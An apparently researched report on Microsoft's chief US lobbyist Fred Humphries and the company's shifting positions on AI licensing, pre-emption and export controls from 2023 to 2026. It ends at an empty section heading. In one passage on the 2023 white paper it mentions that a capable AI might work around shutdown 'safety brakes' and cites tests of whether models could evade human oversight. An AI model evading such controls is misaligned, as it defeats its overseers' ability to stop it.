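# Fred Humphries and Microsoft's lobbying on US AI legislation

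## Who Fred Humphries is and what he has said in public

Fred Humphries is Microsoft's Corporate Vice President for US Government Affairs, which covers federal, state and local government. He is a registered lobbyist and has led the company's lobbying in Washington since 2009. Microsoft sells AI systems to businesses, governments and the public, many of them built on models from its partner OpenAI, so it has a direct stake in US AI law. In 2023 it called on the government to license the most powerful AI models, and it has since taken positions on several federal and state measures. Humphries's department presents the company's case to lawmakers and officials, while most of the public statements have come from Microsoft's president, Brad Smith.

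### Career

Humphries studied political science at Morehouse College in Atlanta and law at Temple University in Philadelphia, where he finished in 1986. The fullest dated list of his early jobs appeared with an interview in National Journal, a Washington publication on politics and policy. It begins in Tennessee, where he was director of policy planning at the state's Department of Mental Health from 1990 to 1993 and legislative liaison for Governor Ned Ray McWherter in 1993. The liaison job was similar to lobbying because it involved handling the governor's dealings with the state legislature.

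Later in 1993 he became chief of staff to Representative Sanford Bishop, a Democrat from Georgia. He left in 1994 to become the Democratic National Committee's political director for the South. From 1995 to 1997 he was assistant director of congressional affairs at the American Medical Association, the main professional body for US doctors. He then went back to Congress for two years as a senior policy adviser to Richard Gephardt of Missouri, who led the Democratic minority in the House. In 1999 he joined the telecommunications company Qwest as vice president and executive director of public policy, and in 2000 he returned to the Democratic National Committee as political director. He told National Journal that he had also worked in four presidential campaigns.

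Microsoft hired him in the same year. He started as Director of State Governmental Affairs and built a team to deal with governors, mayors and local officials in every state capital, according to *Fred Humphries*, a biography from the Meridian International Center, a Washington diplomacy organisation on whose board he sits. He did that for about eight years before taking over the federal side. Eggerton reported in *Microsoft Taps New Chief Lobbyist* that Humphries would succeed Jack Krumholtz, who had been with the company since 1995, and would move to Washington, D.C., in January. The announcement came after an advertising deal between Google and Yahoo, which Microsoft had lobbied hard to stop, collapsed in November 2008. According to Meridian, Humphries became managing director of US Government Affairs in 2009 and took his present title in 2015.

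Other biographies differ on some details. Aspen Ideas Festival's *Fred Humphries* lists him as a managing director from his first day at Microsoft and in his "current role since 2009", which combines the two later promotions. *Frederick S. Humphries, Jr*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank whose board he sits on, names U.S. West as his telecommunications employer. Qwest took over U.S. West in 2000, which may account for the difference. National Journal places him at Microsoft's Washington office from 2000, while Eggerton wrote that he worked from the headquarters in Redmond, near Seattle, until his promotion. These differences don't change the outline of his career. He alternated between Democratic politics and corporate or professional lobbying until 2000 and has worked at Microsoft since.

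He appears still to hold the post. At the end of October 2026, the website of SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, had a speaker profile listing him under his usual title. Morehouse College's page on him as a trustee, *Fred Humphries, J.D. '83*, also gives that title. Such profiles can be out of date, and the SANS text matches Meridian's almost word for word, so those two count as one source. But the trade press would normally report the departure of a chief lobbyist after 17 years, and no such report has turned up.

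### The job

Meridian describes Humphries as Microsoft's "chief public policy advocate, internally and externally" on federal, state and civic affairs. He sets the company's strategy for dealing with government on artificial intelligence, cloud computing, privacy, trade, cybersecurity, education, racial equity and immigration. AI is a fairly recent addition. *Frederick S. Humphries, Jr*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defence and foreign policy think tank, gives a similar list that includes taxes but not AI. It is probably several years older, since it also mentions his seat on the board of the Internet Association, a trade group that closed in 2021.

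Humphries describes his work in a short careers video for students. The transcript is on Florida International University's careers site, under the title *Fred Humphries, Corporate VP of US Government Affairs, Microsoft*. He calls himself an "ambassador" to the White House, the executive branch, Capitol Hill and the states. He describes much of the job as teaching Democrats and Republicans who use technology but "need some more education" on privacy, security and the cloud.

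He then describes what he might do in a busy week. That morning, 10 October, he was checking on an application for a licence to do business with Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment. Microsoft had met the guidelines and filed the papers, and was waiting for an answer. On another day he might try to persuade other countries to accept common norms for cybersecurity, or work on a privacy initiative that campaigners in California hoped to put on the ballot. The video doesn't give the year, but the details fit 2019: the US government restricted sales to Huawei that May, and Californians voted on the privacy measure in November 2020. He doesn't mention AI, but his examples show how wide the job is. They include a request to a federal agency on behalf of one company, work closer to diplomacy, and a state law that voters would decide without any legislature.

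### Four terms of US law

Lobbying on AI can aim at several kinds of result, some with much more force than others. A *statute* is a law passed by a legislature. To enact a federal statute, the House and Senate must approve the same text and the president must sign it, though two-thirds of each chamber can override a veto. Each state has its own legislature and statutes.

An *executive order* is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. Congress does not vote on it. The order must be based on powers that the Constitution or a statute already gives the president, and the next president can cancel it at will.

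A *voluntary commitment* is a company's public promise to do something that no statute requires. A company that breaks one mainly risks its reputation, although the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, can sometimes act against a company whose promises mislead customers.

*Pre-emption* is the overriding of state law by federal law. The Constitution gives federal law priority where the two conflict, and Congress can also pass a statute that bars states from regulating a subject at all. An executive order generally cannot pre-empt state law unless a statute authorises it. Companies that operate nationwide often favour pre-emption because it replaces up to fifty sets of rules with one. Opponents object most strongly when Congress would remove state rules without replacing them.

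### Who handles AI policy at Microsoft

Humphries is one of several executives involved in AI policy, and Smith, the vice chair and president, is more senior. Smith oversees the corporate, external and legal affairs division, according to Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft Taps New Legal Chief in Latest C-suite Reshuffle* (2025). *Brad Smith*, from the Conference Board, a business research group, lists his staff as roughly 2,000 people in 54 countries and includes representing Microsoft publicly on AI among his duties. Smith's remit grew again in September 2026, when Microsoft moved its communications staff out of marketing and under him, as Bishop (2026) reported in *Internal memos* for the technology news site GeekWire.

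Lisa Monaco joined Microsoft in 2025 as President of Microsoft Global Affairs. She had been Deputy Attorney General, the second-ranking post in the Justice Department, under President Biden. According to Aspen Security Forum's *Lisa Monaco*, she leads the company's global policy work, including AI governance, and its dealings with governments and international organisations. In September 2025, President Trump wrote on Truth Social that Microsoft should dismiss her immediately, and the company declined to comment, according to the technology news site The Stack.

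As described, her duties overlap with Humphries's. According to Meridian, he oversees Microsoft's team for the United Nations and other international organisations, and chairs a Global Government Affairs Council that reviews the company's government work worldwide. Either they share these duties or his biography describes the arrangement before she arrived. Neither biography states whether he reports to her, to Smith or to someone else.

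People outside the lobbying department also do some of Microsoft's AI policy work. Frank Torres spent 17 years in US Government Affairs, where he led its efforts on privacy, government access to data and AI, before becoming director of public policy in Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI. Silicon Flatirons, a technology policy centre at the University of Colorado, says in *Frank Torres* that he helped develop Microsoft's positions on AI and advocate for them in that role. Responsible AI is now part of the Trusted Technology Group, which Jenny Lay-Flurrie has headed since February 2026, according to GeekWire. Humphries therefore did not necessarily originate the positions his staff take to Congress.

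### His public record on AI

Humphries's first recorded remark on AI was half a sentence in the National Journal interview, which is undated but evidently took place in 2020. Asked which big policy issues Microsoft was facing, he began with Covid-19 and the company's efforts to work with the administration on the response, and added that "there's a cloud play, there's an AI aspect as well". He then discussed cybersecurity, disinformation, and trust, which he said technology companies have to earn. He presented AI as a tool that might help in a pandemic, and regulation of it did not come up.

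His writing for Microsoft's policy blog, *Microsoft on the Issues*, is only slightly more informative. In May 2026 his author archive there held eight posts, dated from July 2015 to June 2021. Three were about legislation. Two, from 2015, backed the Every Child Achieves Act and its successor, the Every Student Succeeds Act, because they would help science and mathematics teaching. The third, from 2017, welcomed Senate progress on reforming the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, the 1986 statute on government access to emails and other private messages. Four more covered Microsoft's support for the 2016 Republican and Democratic conventions, the opening of the Smithsonian's National Museum of African American History and Culture, the reopening of the National Children's Museum, and the company's annual report on racial equity. None of these seven posts has AI in its title.

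The eighth, *Stronger Together*, does touch on AI law. Humphries and Casper Klynge, then Microsoft's vice president for European government affairs, published it on 15 June 2021, in the week of a summit between President Biden and the EU's leaders. *Stronger Together* called for a "transatlantic technology alliance" between the United States and the European Union. It proposed coordination on technology governance, "if not full convergence", in five areas: democratic institutions, norms for responsible technology, data flows across the Atlantic, fair trade rules, and help for small businesses.

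AI comes under the second of these. Humphries and Klynge wrote that much more had to happen to build public and government trust in new technologies, especially AI and open data. They were "encouraged by positive signals from the U.S. administration" about the European Commission's proposed AI law, and saw this as a possible foundation for regulatory cooperation. The Commission had published the proposal in April 2021, and it later became the EU's AI Act, which sorts AI systems by risk and puts duties on those who make and use them.

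In 2021, Microsoft's chief lobbyist was willing to put his name to a favorable remark about AI regulation in principle. But Humphries and Klynge endorsed no particular clause of the European proposal, and they did not ask Congress for a US AI statute. They also wrote on the company's behalf ("At Microsoft, we believe"), so even this passage does not show his personal opinion. The post came 17 months before the release of ChatGPT, when Congress was not yet actively considering a licensing regime for powerful models or the pre-emption of state AI laws.

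No later public remark by Humphries on AI legislation has turned up in the press or from a panel, though he may have posted about it on LinkedIn. The record is thin for someone whose official duties start with AI, in large part because lobbyists do most of their work in private meetings and calls with legislators, officials and their staff. The law requires Microsoft to disclose what it spends on lobbying and which issues it raises, but nobody has to publish what lobbyists say in these conversations.

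Microsoft has also had people other than Humphries do the public part of the work. Smith was the company's witness at a Senate hearing on AI legislation in September 2023, as Tech Policy Press recorded. He spoke publicly about Washington's AI policy again in July 2026, in remarks that Nolan (2026) reported for *Fortune*. Bylines on Microsoft's policy blog in early 2024 include Smith's, on AI deepfakes in elections, and that of Lillian Barnard, president of Microsoft Africa, on governing AI in Africa. Even a review of that year's Washington state legislative session, a government affairs topic, carried the byline of Colleen Kerr, a lawyer who works on state affairs.

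Prudence is probably part of it too. Humphries came up through the Democratic Party and now has to deal with a Republican White House, and he says in the careers video that he talks to both parties. A signed article on a contested bill would please some of the people he needs to see and annoy others, and Smith can make the same argument with less damage to those relationships. Trade associations can also argue for a policy without any one member having to put its name to it. The CNAS biography lists Humphries on the boards of two that lobby in Washington, the Information Technology Industry Council and the National Association of Manufacturers.

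## The 2023 proposal to license powerful AI models, and the Biden White House

On 25 May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT, Smith presented Microsoft's plan for AI law at an event in Washington, according to GeekWire's *How can humanity reap AI's rewards and minimize its risks?* The week before, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked Congress to license the most capable AI models. Microsoft endorsed the idea and added considerable detail.

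The accompanying white paper, Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023), has a foreword by Smith and makes five points:

1. Governments should build on the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards body, had published that January.
2. The law should require "safety brakes" on AI that controls critical infrastructure, such as the power grid.
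3. New law should place different duties on those who run AI applications, those who develop models and those who operate data centres.
4. Companies should be more open about their AI, and academic and non-profit researchers should get more access to it.
5. Government and business should work together to use AI on social problems.

The licensing regime comes under the third point. A developer would need government permission before building or releasing certain powerful models.

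### How the scheme would have worked

Applications are the products that people use, such as ChatGPT or a bank's loan software. Microsoft wanted existing law to govern most of them. The law already bars banks from discriminating by race when they grant mortgages, whether or not they use AI, so Microsoft saw no need for a new statute on that. But it thought existing regulators would need more AI experts. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, would have to judge the use of AI in drug trials.

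Microsoft proposed new rules and licences for the underlying models, and a new federal agency to issue them. It wanted these to cover only a small class of "highly capable" models, because their abilities are hard to predict. Despite testing, Microsoft had sometimes discovered a model's limits only after a controlled release to users. It also argued that society should not depend on developers' self-restraint.

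Data centres would need licences too. Few organisations have the equipment to train a powerful model, so a regulator can monitor data centres more easily than it can monitor every programmer. The supercomputer that Microsoft built for OpenAI in Iowa, for example, had more than 10,000 advanced graphics processors, the chips that do most of the computation.

The agency would first have to decide which models count as highly capable. Microsoft suggested starting with the amount of computing used in training, which is easy to measure. It warned that this measure would quickly become outdated, because better methods produce the same abilities with less computing. It wanted the agency to move soon to a threshold based on what a model can do.

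Under the proposal, a company planning a model well beyond GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time, would need a licence because its training run would exceed the threshold. It would either rent space in a licensed data centre or build its own and apply for a licence for that. It would notify the agency before training started. The data-centre operator might also have to report any customer whose computing use looked like a large training run, which would expose a developer that hadn't notified the agency. The company would assess the model for dangerous or unexpected abilities at several checkpoints, and then its own staff and outside experts would test it. If the results satisfied the agency, it would license the model for certain uses.

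After release, the company monitors the model and tells the agency about new risks. For sensitive uses, the company or its cloud provider checks who the customers are, as banks do to prevent money laundering. A bank can then use the model to screen mortgage applications under existing law. An electricity company that uses the model to help run the grid must also have safety brakes.

Microsoft defined a safety brake as a mechanism that detects unintended behaviour and can disengage the AI system or shut it down. The white paper compared it to the elevator brake that Elisha Otis demonstrated in 1854 by cutting his elevator's cable. The government would decide which systems need a brake, and Microsoft suggested those that act on large networks, handle physical inputs and outputs, work at least partly on their own, and could do large-scale harm. A power company's customer-service chatbot would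 be exempt. Developers would build the brakes, operators would test them regularly, and the licensed data centre would have a second brake in case the first failed.

Microsoft acknowledged that a sufficiently capable AI might work around its brakes, but said that the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, had tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude and found them unable to evade human oversight. Those tests covered only the models of the day. Microsoft accepted that testing would have to continue, but gave no reason to think that brakes would hold against a much stronger system.

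The white paper also left open the hardest decisions about licences. It gave no threshold figure, no test result that would require the agency to refuse a licence, and no deadline for a decision. Those details would largely determine whether licensing was a serious check or a formality.

### The Blumenthal-Hawley framework

Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, announced their own outline for an AI law on 8 September 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). They led the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law.

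The text published by Senator Blumenthal's office begins with a licensing regime run by an independent oversight body. To get a licence, a developer would have to manage risks, test models before deployment, control its data and report serious incidents. The body could audit applicants, and its staff would face strict conflict-of-interest rules. The senators also wanted people harmed by AI to be able to sue. They called for export controls on advanced AI, disclosure of training data and model limits, labels on deepfakes, and protections for consumers and children.

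Their licensing regime was broader than Microsoft's. It covered "sophisticated general-purpose" models, with GPT-4 as the example, and also any model used in a high-risk situation such as facial recognition. Microsoft had proposed licensing frontier models and data centres and leaving most applications to existing law.

Smith testified before the subcommittee four days later. In his written testimony, *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (Smith, 2023), he called the framework "a strong and positive step". He supported the oversight body, the licences, testing before deployment, safety brakes and separate duties for AI developers and deployers. He also agreed that Congress should replace Section 230, which shields online services from liability for what their users post, with rules better suited to AI. His written testimony did not address the senators' proposal to let injured people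 sue.

His reservations were mostly about detail. He asked Congress to consider how licences would affect open models, which developers publish for anyone to download and modify. He wanted other countries to recognise US safety approvals, as they do for aircraft, and he asked the senators to add more on the government's own use of AI. He was also less definite about developers' duties than Microsoft had been in its May white paper, where it "envisioned" advance notice of large training runs and thorough risk assessments as conditions of a licence. In September, Smith wrote that a regime "may require" them.

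### The hearing of 12 September 2023

According to the hearing transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2025), Smith called for licences for the highest-risk applications as well as for frontier models, going further than the white paper in that respect. He compared a licence to a gate that a developer must pass through before making either available.

Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia pressed Smith on who would need the licence, and for what. Smith answered that it should mostly be a licence to deploy, while a developer might only have to tell the oversight body when a training run began and ended. This was a narrower demand than the white paper's, which covered licences "to develop or deploy". Ossoff then asked whether Microsoft would need a licence to put a GPT model into Office, or whether the model itself would need one before OpenAI could offer it to Microsoft.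 Smith said it was more the latter. He compared this to Boeing having to get a new aircraft certified before United Airlines can fly it, and imagined a future "GPT-12" going through something similar.

Hawley was more interested in what Microsoft would do without a law. He asked Smith to raise the minimum age for Bing Chat, the company's chatbot. Smith, who believed the minimum was 13, declined to commit and said he was not asking for trust: "That's why you have a licensing obligation." Hawley pointed out that no such obligation existed yet. Smith supported a future legal duty on the whole industry but would not accept a specific restriction on his own product that afternoon.

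William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, accepted that AI in high-risk sectors might need licences. But he wanted regulation to depend on how a model is used, since a mistake in a medical procedure matters far more than one in a building's heating. He called uncontrollable general AI "science fiction" and argued that a human should stand between an AI's output and any serious harm. He also doubted that a government could control who creates models. Developers can train them in any country, and even a very large one fits on a USB drive. Nvidia had an interest in keeping the number of developers high, because it sells chips to developers of all sizes, but the point about portability is still valid.

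Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, argued that transparency, reducing bias and ethical principles were "half measures" because they do not change the industry's financial incentives. He was also wary of audits and certifications, which companies can turn into box-ticking. He wanted liability for defective design, duties of loyalty and care towards the people whose data companies use, and outright bans on practices such as emotion recognition and predictive policing. Smith told the senators that Hartzog was right about half measures, but did not endorse the bans.

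### Objections to licensing

A common objection is that licences protect the companies that already lead the market, because start-ups often lack the money for lawyers, testers and a long wait for approval. Dally warned against concentrating AI "in the hands of a few powerful firms" and said that academics and entrepreneurs should not face huge barriers. Microsoft, one of the world's largest data centre operators, had an additional interest because its scheme would have required developers of frontier models to use licensed data centres.

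Microsoft replied that few models would need a licence, that developers could choose from several licensed providers, and that they could also qualify with their own data centres. Smith told Ossoff that a licence should not be so hard to get that only a few big companies could get one. These replies address the worry about small developers, who would mostly fall below the threshold. They are much weaker for a new company trying to catch up at the frontier, which would have to pay for compliance before it had any revenue from the model.

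Licensing is harder to apply to open models because once a developer has published one, it cannot monitor every copy or keep them all in licensed data centres. Smith acknowledged the difficulty and gave the example of an academic who builds a small open model that does only four things well, one of which could help someone create a dangerous virus. A threshold based on computing power would miss that model. He said that Microsoft was building safety systems into its data centres so that open models could run there without causing such harm. Those systems would not cover a copy on someone's own computer, as Ossoff suggested when he asked how anyone would know about a model on an offline device. Smith's partial answer was cooperation between like-minded governments, and he cited the customer checks that banks have carried out for decades.

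Google opposed the new agency, telling the Commerce Department in June 2023 that instead of a "Department of AI" it preferred a "hub-and-spoke" arrangement, in which a central body such as NIST would advise each industry's regulators. Google and Microsoft agreed that existing regulators should oversee applications of AI, and Microsoft's white paper quoted Google on the need for those regulators to update their rules. The companies differed on whether frontier models needed their own regulator. Smith told the subcommittee that a single agency could not deal with every harm, and that the FDA should go on approving drugs. This is a fairly good answer to the objection that a new agency would duplicate existing ones, since none of them was responsible for a general-purpose model before someone put it to a particular use.

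### What happened in Congress

Blumenthal said at the hearing that he hoped for legislation by the end of the year. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, doubted that Congress was ready to write a bill "that looks like somebody designed it on purpose" and expected only small steps. The framework never became law. A year later, AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), an entry in an online archive of AI policy documents, still listed it as a proposal.

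Four other senators, Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King, made a similar proposal for federal oversight of only the largest and most advanced models (Senator Reed's office, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*). A group led by Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, left most of the drafting to committees.

In September 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a narrower bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It would create a testing programme at the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer that deployed such a model without taking part would face a fine of $1 million a day, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). This would work much like a licence, though the bill would not create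 a new agency. In June 2026, the tracking site Legisletter's *S. 2938* page showed no action since the Senate sent the bill to its Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced.

### The White House meeting and the voluntary commitments

The Biden administration began talks with the companies before Microsoft published its plan. On 4 May 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris and senior officials met the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google, and President Biden dropped in. The White House (2023) reported that they discussed being open about AI systems, testing them, and protecting them from attack. Harris said afterwards that companies had an "ethical, moral, and legal responsibility" for the safety of their products, as quoted in WilmerHale's *White House Announces Initiatives to Promote "Responsible" AI Innovation* (2023). Microsoft presented several of the promises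 in its white paper as a response to this meeting.

On 21 July, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to test models for dangerous abilities before release, protect them from theft, share information about risks, and help people recognise AI-generated images and sound. JD Supra's *Tech Giants Pledge Responsible AI* (2023) noted that the promises applied only to models more powerful than the existing frontier. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, joined on the day of the Senate hearing.

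Microsoft accepted all of these and added more. In a list of 14 commitments, Microsoft (2023) promised to follow the NIST framework, publish a yearly report on its handling of AI, and write a safety plan before training any highly capable model of its own. It promised less for OpenAI's models, the most advanced it then offered, saying it would refer customers to whatever test results OpenAI released.

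Three of the 14 promises concerned public policy. Microsoft said it would support a licensing regime for highly capable models, customer checks for AI services, and a public national registry of high-risk AI systems. Such promises to a government are unusual because they commit a company to a lobbying position. They are also hard to enforce, since Microsoft did not define how much support it would give or for how long. At first it kept to its position, backing a coordinated global licensing regime on 26 October 2023, before an international AI summit in Britain, according to AGORA's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Microsoft)* (2023).

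None of these documents describes a role for Humphries. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, is the only person from Microsoft on the White House's list for the May meeting. Microsoft's *Our commitments to advance safe, secure, and trustworthy AI* (2023), the July announcement, thanks six colleagues, mostly engineers and researchers, and Humphries isn't among them. Given his job, he may well have been involved, but no published account shows it.

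### The October 2023 executive order

Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. It used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the president demand information from industry, to require developers of the most powerful models to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, their security measures, who held the finished models, and the results of safety tests. The requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. GPT-4 was below the general threshold by outside estimates, although Blumenthal and Hawley had named it as a model that should need a licence.

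| Subject | What Microsoft sought in 2023 | What the order did |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | A licence from a new agency | Required reports, but no approval |
| Threshold | Computing at first, then abilities | Set a computing threshold that Commerce could revise |
| Testing | Internal and external tests as a condition of the licence | Required developers to report test results, with no pass mark |
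| Data centres | Licences, security standards and customer checks | Required reports on very large computing clusters and told Commerce to propose checks on foreign customers |
| Critical infrastructure | Compulsory safety brakes | Told agencies to assess the risks and write safety guidelines |
| Government purchasing | Suppliers of important systems to attest that they follow the NIST framework | Ordered guidance for agencies on using and buying AI, without a general attestation rule |

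The biggest difference is in the first row. Microsoft's scheme would have let the government stop a release. The order let the government learn that a model had failed a safety test, but gave it no power to keep the model off the market. This was partly because a president cannot create a licensing agency without Congress. Microsoft seems to have understood that, since the only executive order it requested in its white paper concerned government purchasing and the NIST framework.

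President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule to make the required reports quarterly but had not finished it. Developers no longer had to send the government these reports, and there was still no law establishing the licensing regime Microsoft had proposed.

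## Microsoft's positions under the second Trump administration

After Trump returned to office, Microsoft mostly asked Washington for help with building and exporting AI, and Smith stopped calling for licences. In October 2026, he again raised the idea of government sign-off for powerful models.

### The Senate testimony of May 2025

On 8 May 2025, Smith testified to the Senate Commerce Committee with Altman, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD and Michael Intrator of CoreWeave, which runs data centres for AI. The chairman, Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, wanted to know how the United States could beat China in AI. He was planning a bill to create a "regulatory sandbox", which would let companies try out products with some rules relaxed.

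Smith's written testimony, *Winning the AI Race* (Smith, 2025), was largely about construction, training and exports. Microsoft was spending more than $80 billion that fiscal year on AI infrastructure, over half of it in the United States. Smith asked for predictable deadlines on federal permits and a lead agency to guide each application. At the hearing, he said the slowest permit was the Army Corps of Engineers' wetlands permit, which took 18 to 24 months, while state and local permits typically took six to nine months.

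He also estimated that the country would need half a million new electricians over the next decade and suggested using existing apprenticeship funds and tax incentives to train them. He wanted more federal money for basic research, access to government data for training AI models, and AI teaching in schools and community colleges.

Smith objected to the AI Diffusion Rule's caps on shipments of advanced chips to many countries, including Switzerland, Poland and Israel. The Biden administration had issued the rule in its last days. Smith asked the new administration to drop the caps but keep the security standards for data centres abroad. Cruz had announced at the start of the hearing that Trump planned to rescind the rule, so Microsoft was likely to get what it asked for.

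Fortune (2023) reported that Microsoft supported both a licensing regime and a new AI regulator. Smith's written testimony two years later proposes neither, and its "lead agency" would only handle building permits. Smith also praised three of Trump's recent executive orders, on permitting technology, skilled trades and AI education.

In *Transcript*, the Tech Policy Press record of the hearing, Lima-Strong (2025) wrote that all four witnesses had urged a "hands-off approach". That fairly describes Smith's position on licensing. Cruz asked how much harm a "heavy-handed prior approval" process like Europe's would do. Altman said it would be "disastrous". Smith agreed and warned against "pre-approval requirements, including at state levels", saying they would slow innovation. He did not explain why his position had changed since 2023, and no senator asked him to.

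The description fits Smith's other answers less well. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, asked whether the country needed NIST to set AI standards. Altman didn't think so, but Smith did. He added that other bodies often write standards before NIST adopts them. Smith also supported labels on AI-generated images, video and audio, and told Senator Amy Klobuchar that some uses of deepfakes should probably be illegal.

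Smith made the broadest case for federal action in reply to Todd Young, an Indiana Republican. He said that because Congress had never passed a national privacy law, most sizeable American companies now followed European privacy rules at home. He argued that the United States needed its own model if it wanted to influence other countries' AI rules, adding, "You must do something." He had in mind "a lightweight approach" similar to Cruz's idea.

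When Senator John Hickenlooper brought up voluntary independent testing, Altman supported it and Smith had nothing to add. Smith's position on government permission had changed considerably, but he still wanted some federal rules and said so more readily than Altman.

Opinion in Congress had also shifted. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, said he didn't think anyone on his side of the committee was proposing European-style pre-approval. If Microsoft had repeated its 2023 request, it would have been asking for something few of the senators in the room appeared to want.

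### The state-law moratorium

Cruz ended the hearing by asking whether the witnesses would support a ten-year "learning period" on comprehensive state AI laws, or some other form of pre-emption. Smith responded favourably, saying that there were many details to work out, but that it would help the industry to let the federal government lead, "especially in the areas around product safety and pre-release reviews". Of the public statements found from Microsoft executives, this comes closest to endorsing the moratorium.

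Later that month, the House passed the moratorium as part of Trump's budget bill. The moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years, without replacing them with federal rules. In his answer to Cruz, Smith had assumed there would be federal leadership, including reviews of models before release. Microsoft does not seem to have expressed doubts about the House text, though doing so would have been consistent with Smith's answer.

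The evidence that Microsoft lobbied for the moratorium is mostly indirect. The Financial Times reported on 18 June that technology companies' lobbyists were pressing the Senate to adopt it. According to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Seek 10-Year Freeze on State AI Rules*, which summarised that report, Chip Pickering had lobbied for it on behalf of the members of INCOMPAS, the trade association he runs. Those members include Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google. AppleInsider noted that none of the four would comment to the Financial Times.

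Membership alone is weak evidence of a company's position, because a trade association can take positions that some of its members dislike or barely care about. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) linked Microsoft to the measure more directly, calling it the "top priority" for major technology companies including Microsoft and Meta. But Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* found that Microsoft had not mentioned pre-emption in its submission to the administration on AI policy. Amazon's submission complained of a "growing patchwork" of state rules but did not ask Congress to override them either.

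Together, the reports make it likely that Microsoft wanted the moratorium to pass and was content for others to argue for it. They don't establish what Microsoft's own lobbyists told senators, and no report has turned up that Humphries personally lobbied for the measure.

Microsoft's chief scientist, Eric Horvitz, was less enthusiastic about leaving AI unregulated. While the proposal was before Congress, he told a meeting of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence that "guidance, regulation, and reliability controls" help the field advance. He also said, according to Tech.co's *Microsoft Scientist*, that scientists should talk to government agencies that "might be making statements about no regulation, this is going to hold us back".

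The last few words are ambiguous. Horvitz may have meant that a lack of regulation would hold science back, or he may have been paraphrasing officials who think regulation would. The Guardian first reported that he had said bans on regulation would "hold us back". It then appears to have rewritten the story, leaving the milder point that regulation could speed up progress if "done properly". Either way, Horvitz thought good rules were compatible with fast progress, which fits poorly with a ten-year freeze on state rules. But he was speaking as a scientist to other scientists, so his remarks are poor evidence of what Microsoft wanted from Congress. He called for AI governance again in a February 2026 talk, according to The Stanford Daily's *Microsoft CSO calls for AI governance, foresees changes to human existence* (2026).

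In the Senate, the moratorium's supporters had to rewrite it to satisfy the parliamentarian, the official who advises on what a budget bill may contain. Mintz's *Senate Strikes 10-Year State Law Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill* (2025) reported that they still failed to win enough support. State attorneys general, civil rights advocates and some Republican senators argued that it would weaken consumer protection and intrude on states' powers. On 1 July 2025, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

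No public statement by Microsoft on pre-emption since that vote has been found. Smith's answer to Cruz therefore remains the best guide to its position, but he was replying briefly to a friendly question about a proposal and was not asked to defend its text.

### Export controls and the pressure on AI developers in 2026

In June 2026, the Commerce Department cited a cybersecurity risk and forced Anthropic to stop offering two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, anywhere in the world. The department used export-control law, which restricts the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. Weeks later, officials pressed OpenAI to postpone the public release of its GPT-5.6 models and limit early access to partners the government had vetted. Both restrictions had eased by 9 July, when *Fortune* published an interview with Smith, *Microsoft's Brad Smith on Washington's AI policy* (Nolan, 2026).

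Smith thought the government had been right to intervene against Anthropic over an urgent cybersecurity risk, and that frontier models needed assessment before release. But he complained that while "everyone is reluctant to say there should be regulation", the country already had "regulation without transparent or complete rules", and businesses could not plan around it.

He attributed what had happened to a lack of legal powers. By his account, officials first asked Anthropic to take Fable off the market, and Anthropic refused. Their only remaining regulatory tool was an export control, and the way they used it led Anthropic to withdraw the model at home as well as abroad. Nolan reported that legal experts doubted this use of export controls would have survived a court challenge, because Congress had not designed them for AI models that people use online worldwide.

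The two companies had also gone through different processes within weeks of each other. The government had published no standard for deciding which models it would vet, or who counted as a "trusted partner". Some critics said the result looked like a licensing regime without legislation behind it. The comparison is reasonable, although a licensing statute would normally set out how a company applies, what test it has to pass and how it can appeal.

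Smith wanted the government to have better tools. He said it should not be "heavy-handed", but should "have enough of a touch that you can do what needs to be done". This was vaguer than the 2023 white paper. He did not say which agency should assess models, what would count as a failure, or whether the government should be able to block a release. But he accepted that federal officials should sometimes act against a model on safety grounds, which he had not discussed in the Senate a year earlier.

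Microsoft had commercial reasons to want clearer rules. It sells OpenAI's models to its own customers, so a delay at OpenAI can also delay Microsoft. It also sells cloud services abroad, where the Anthropic case had alarmed politicians. A French politician likened the withdrawal to a blockade of the Strait of Hormuz, and the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, called it a lesson in relying on too few suppliers. Smith thought foreigners had misread an attempt to take the model away from everyone, but he conceded that people would not buy American services unless they were sure the supply would continue.

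### The voluntary review framework

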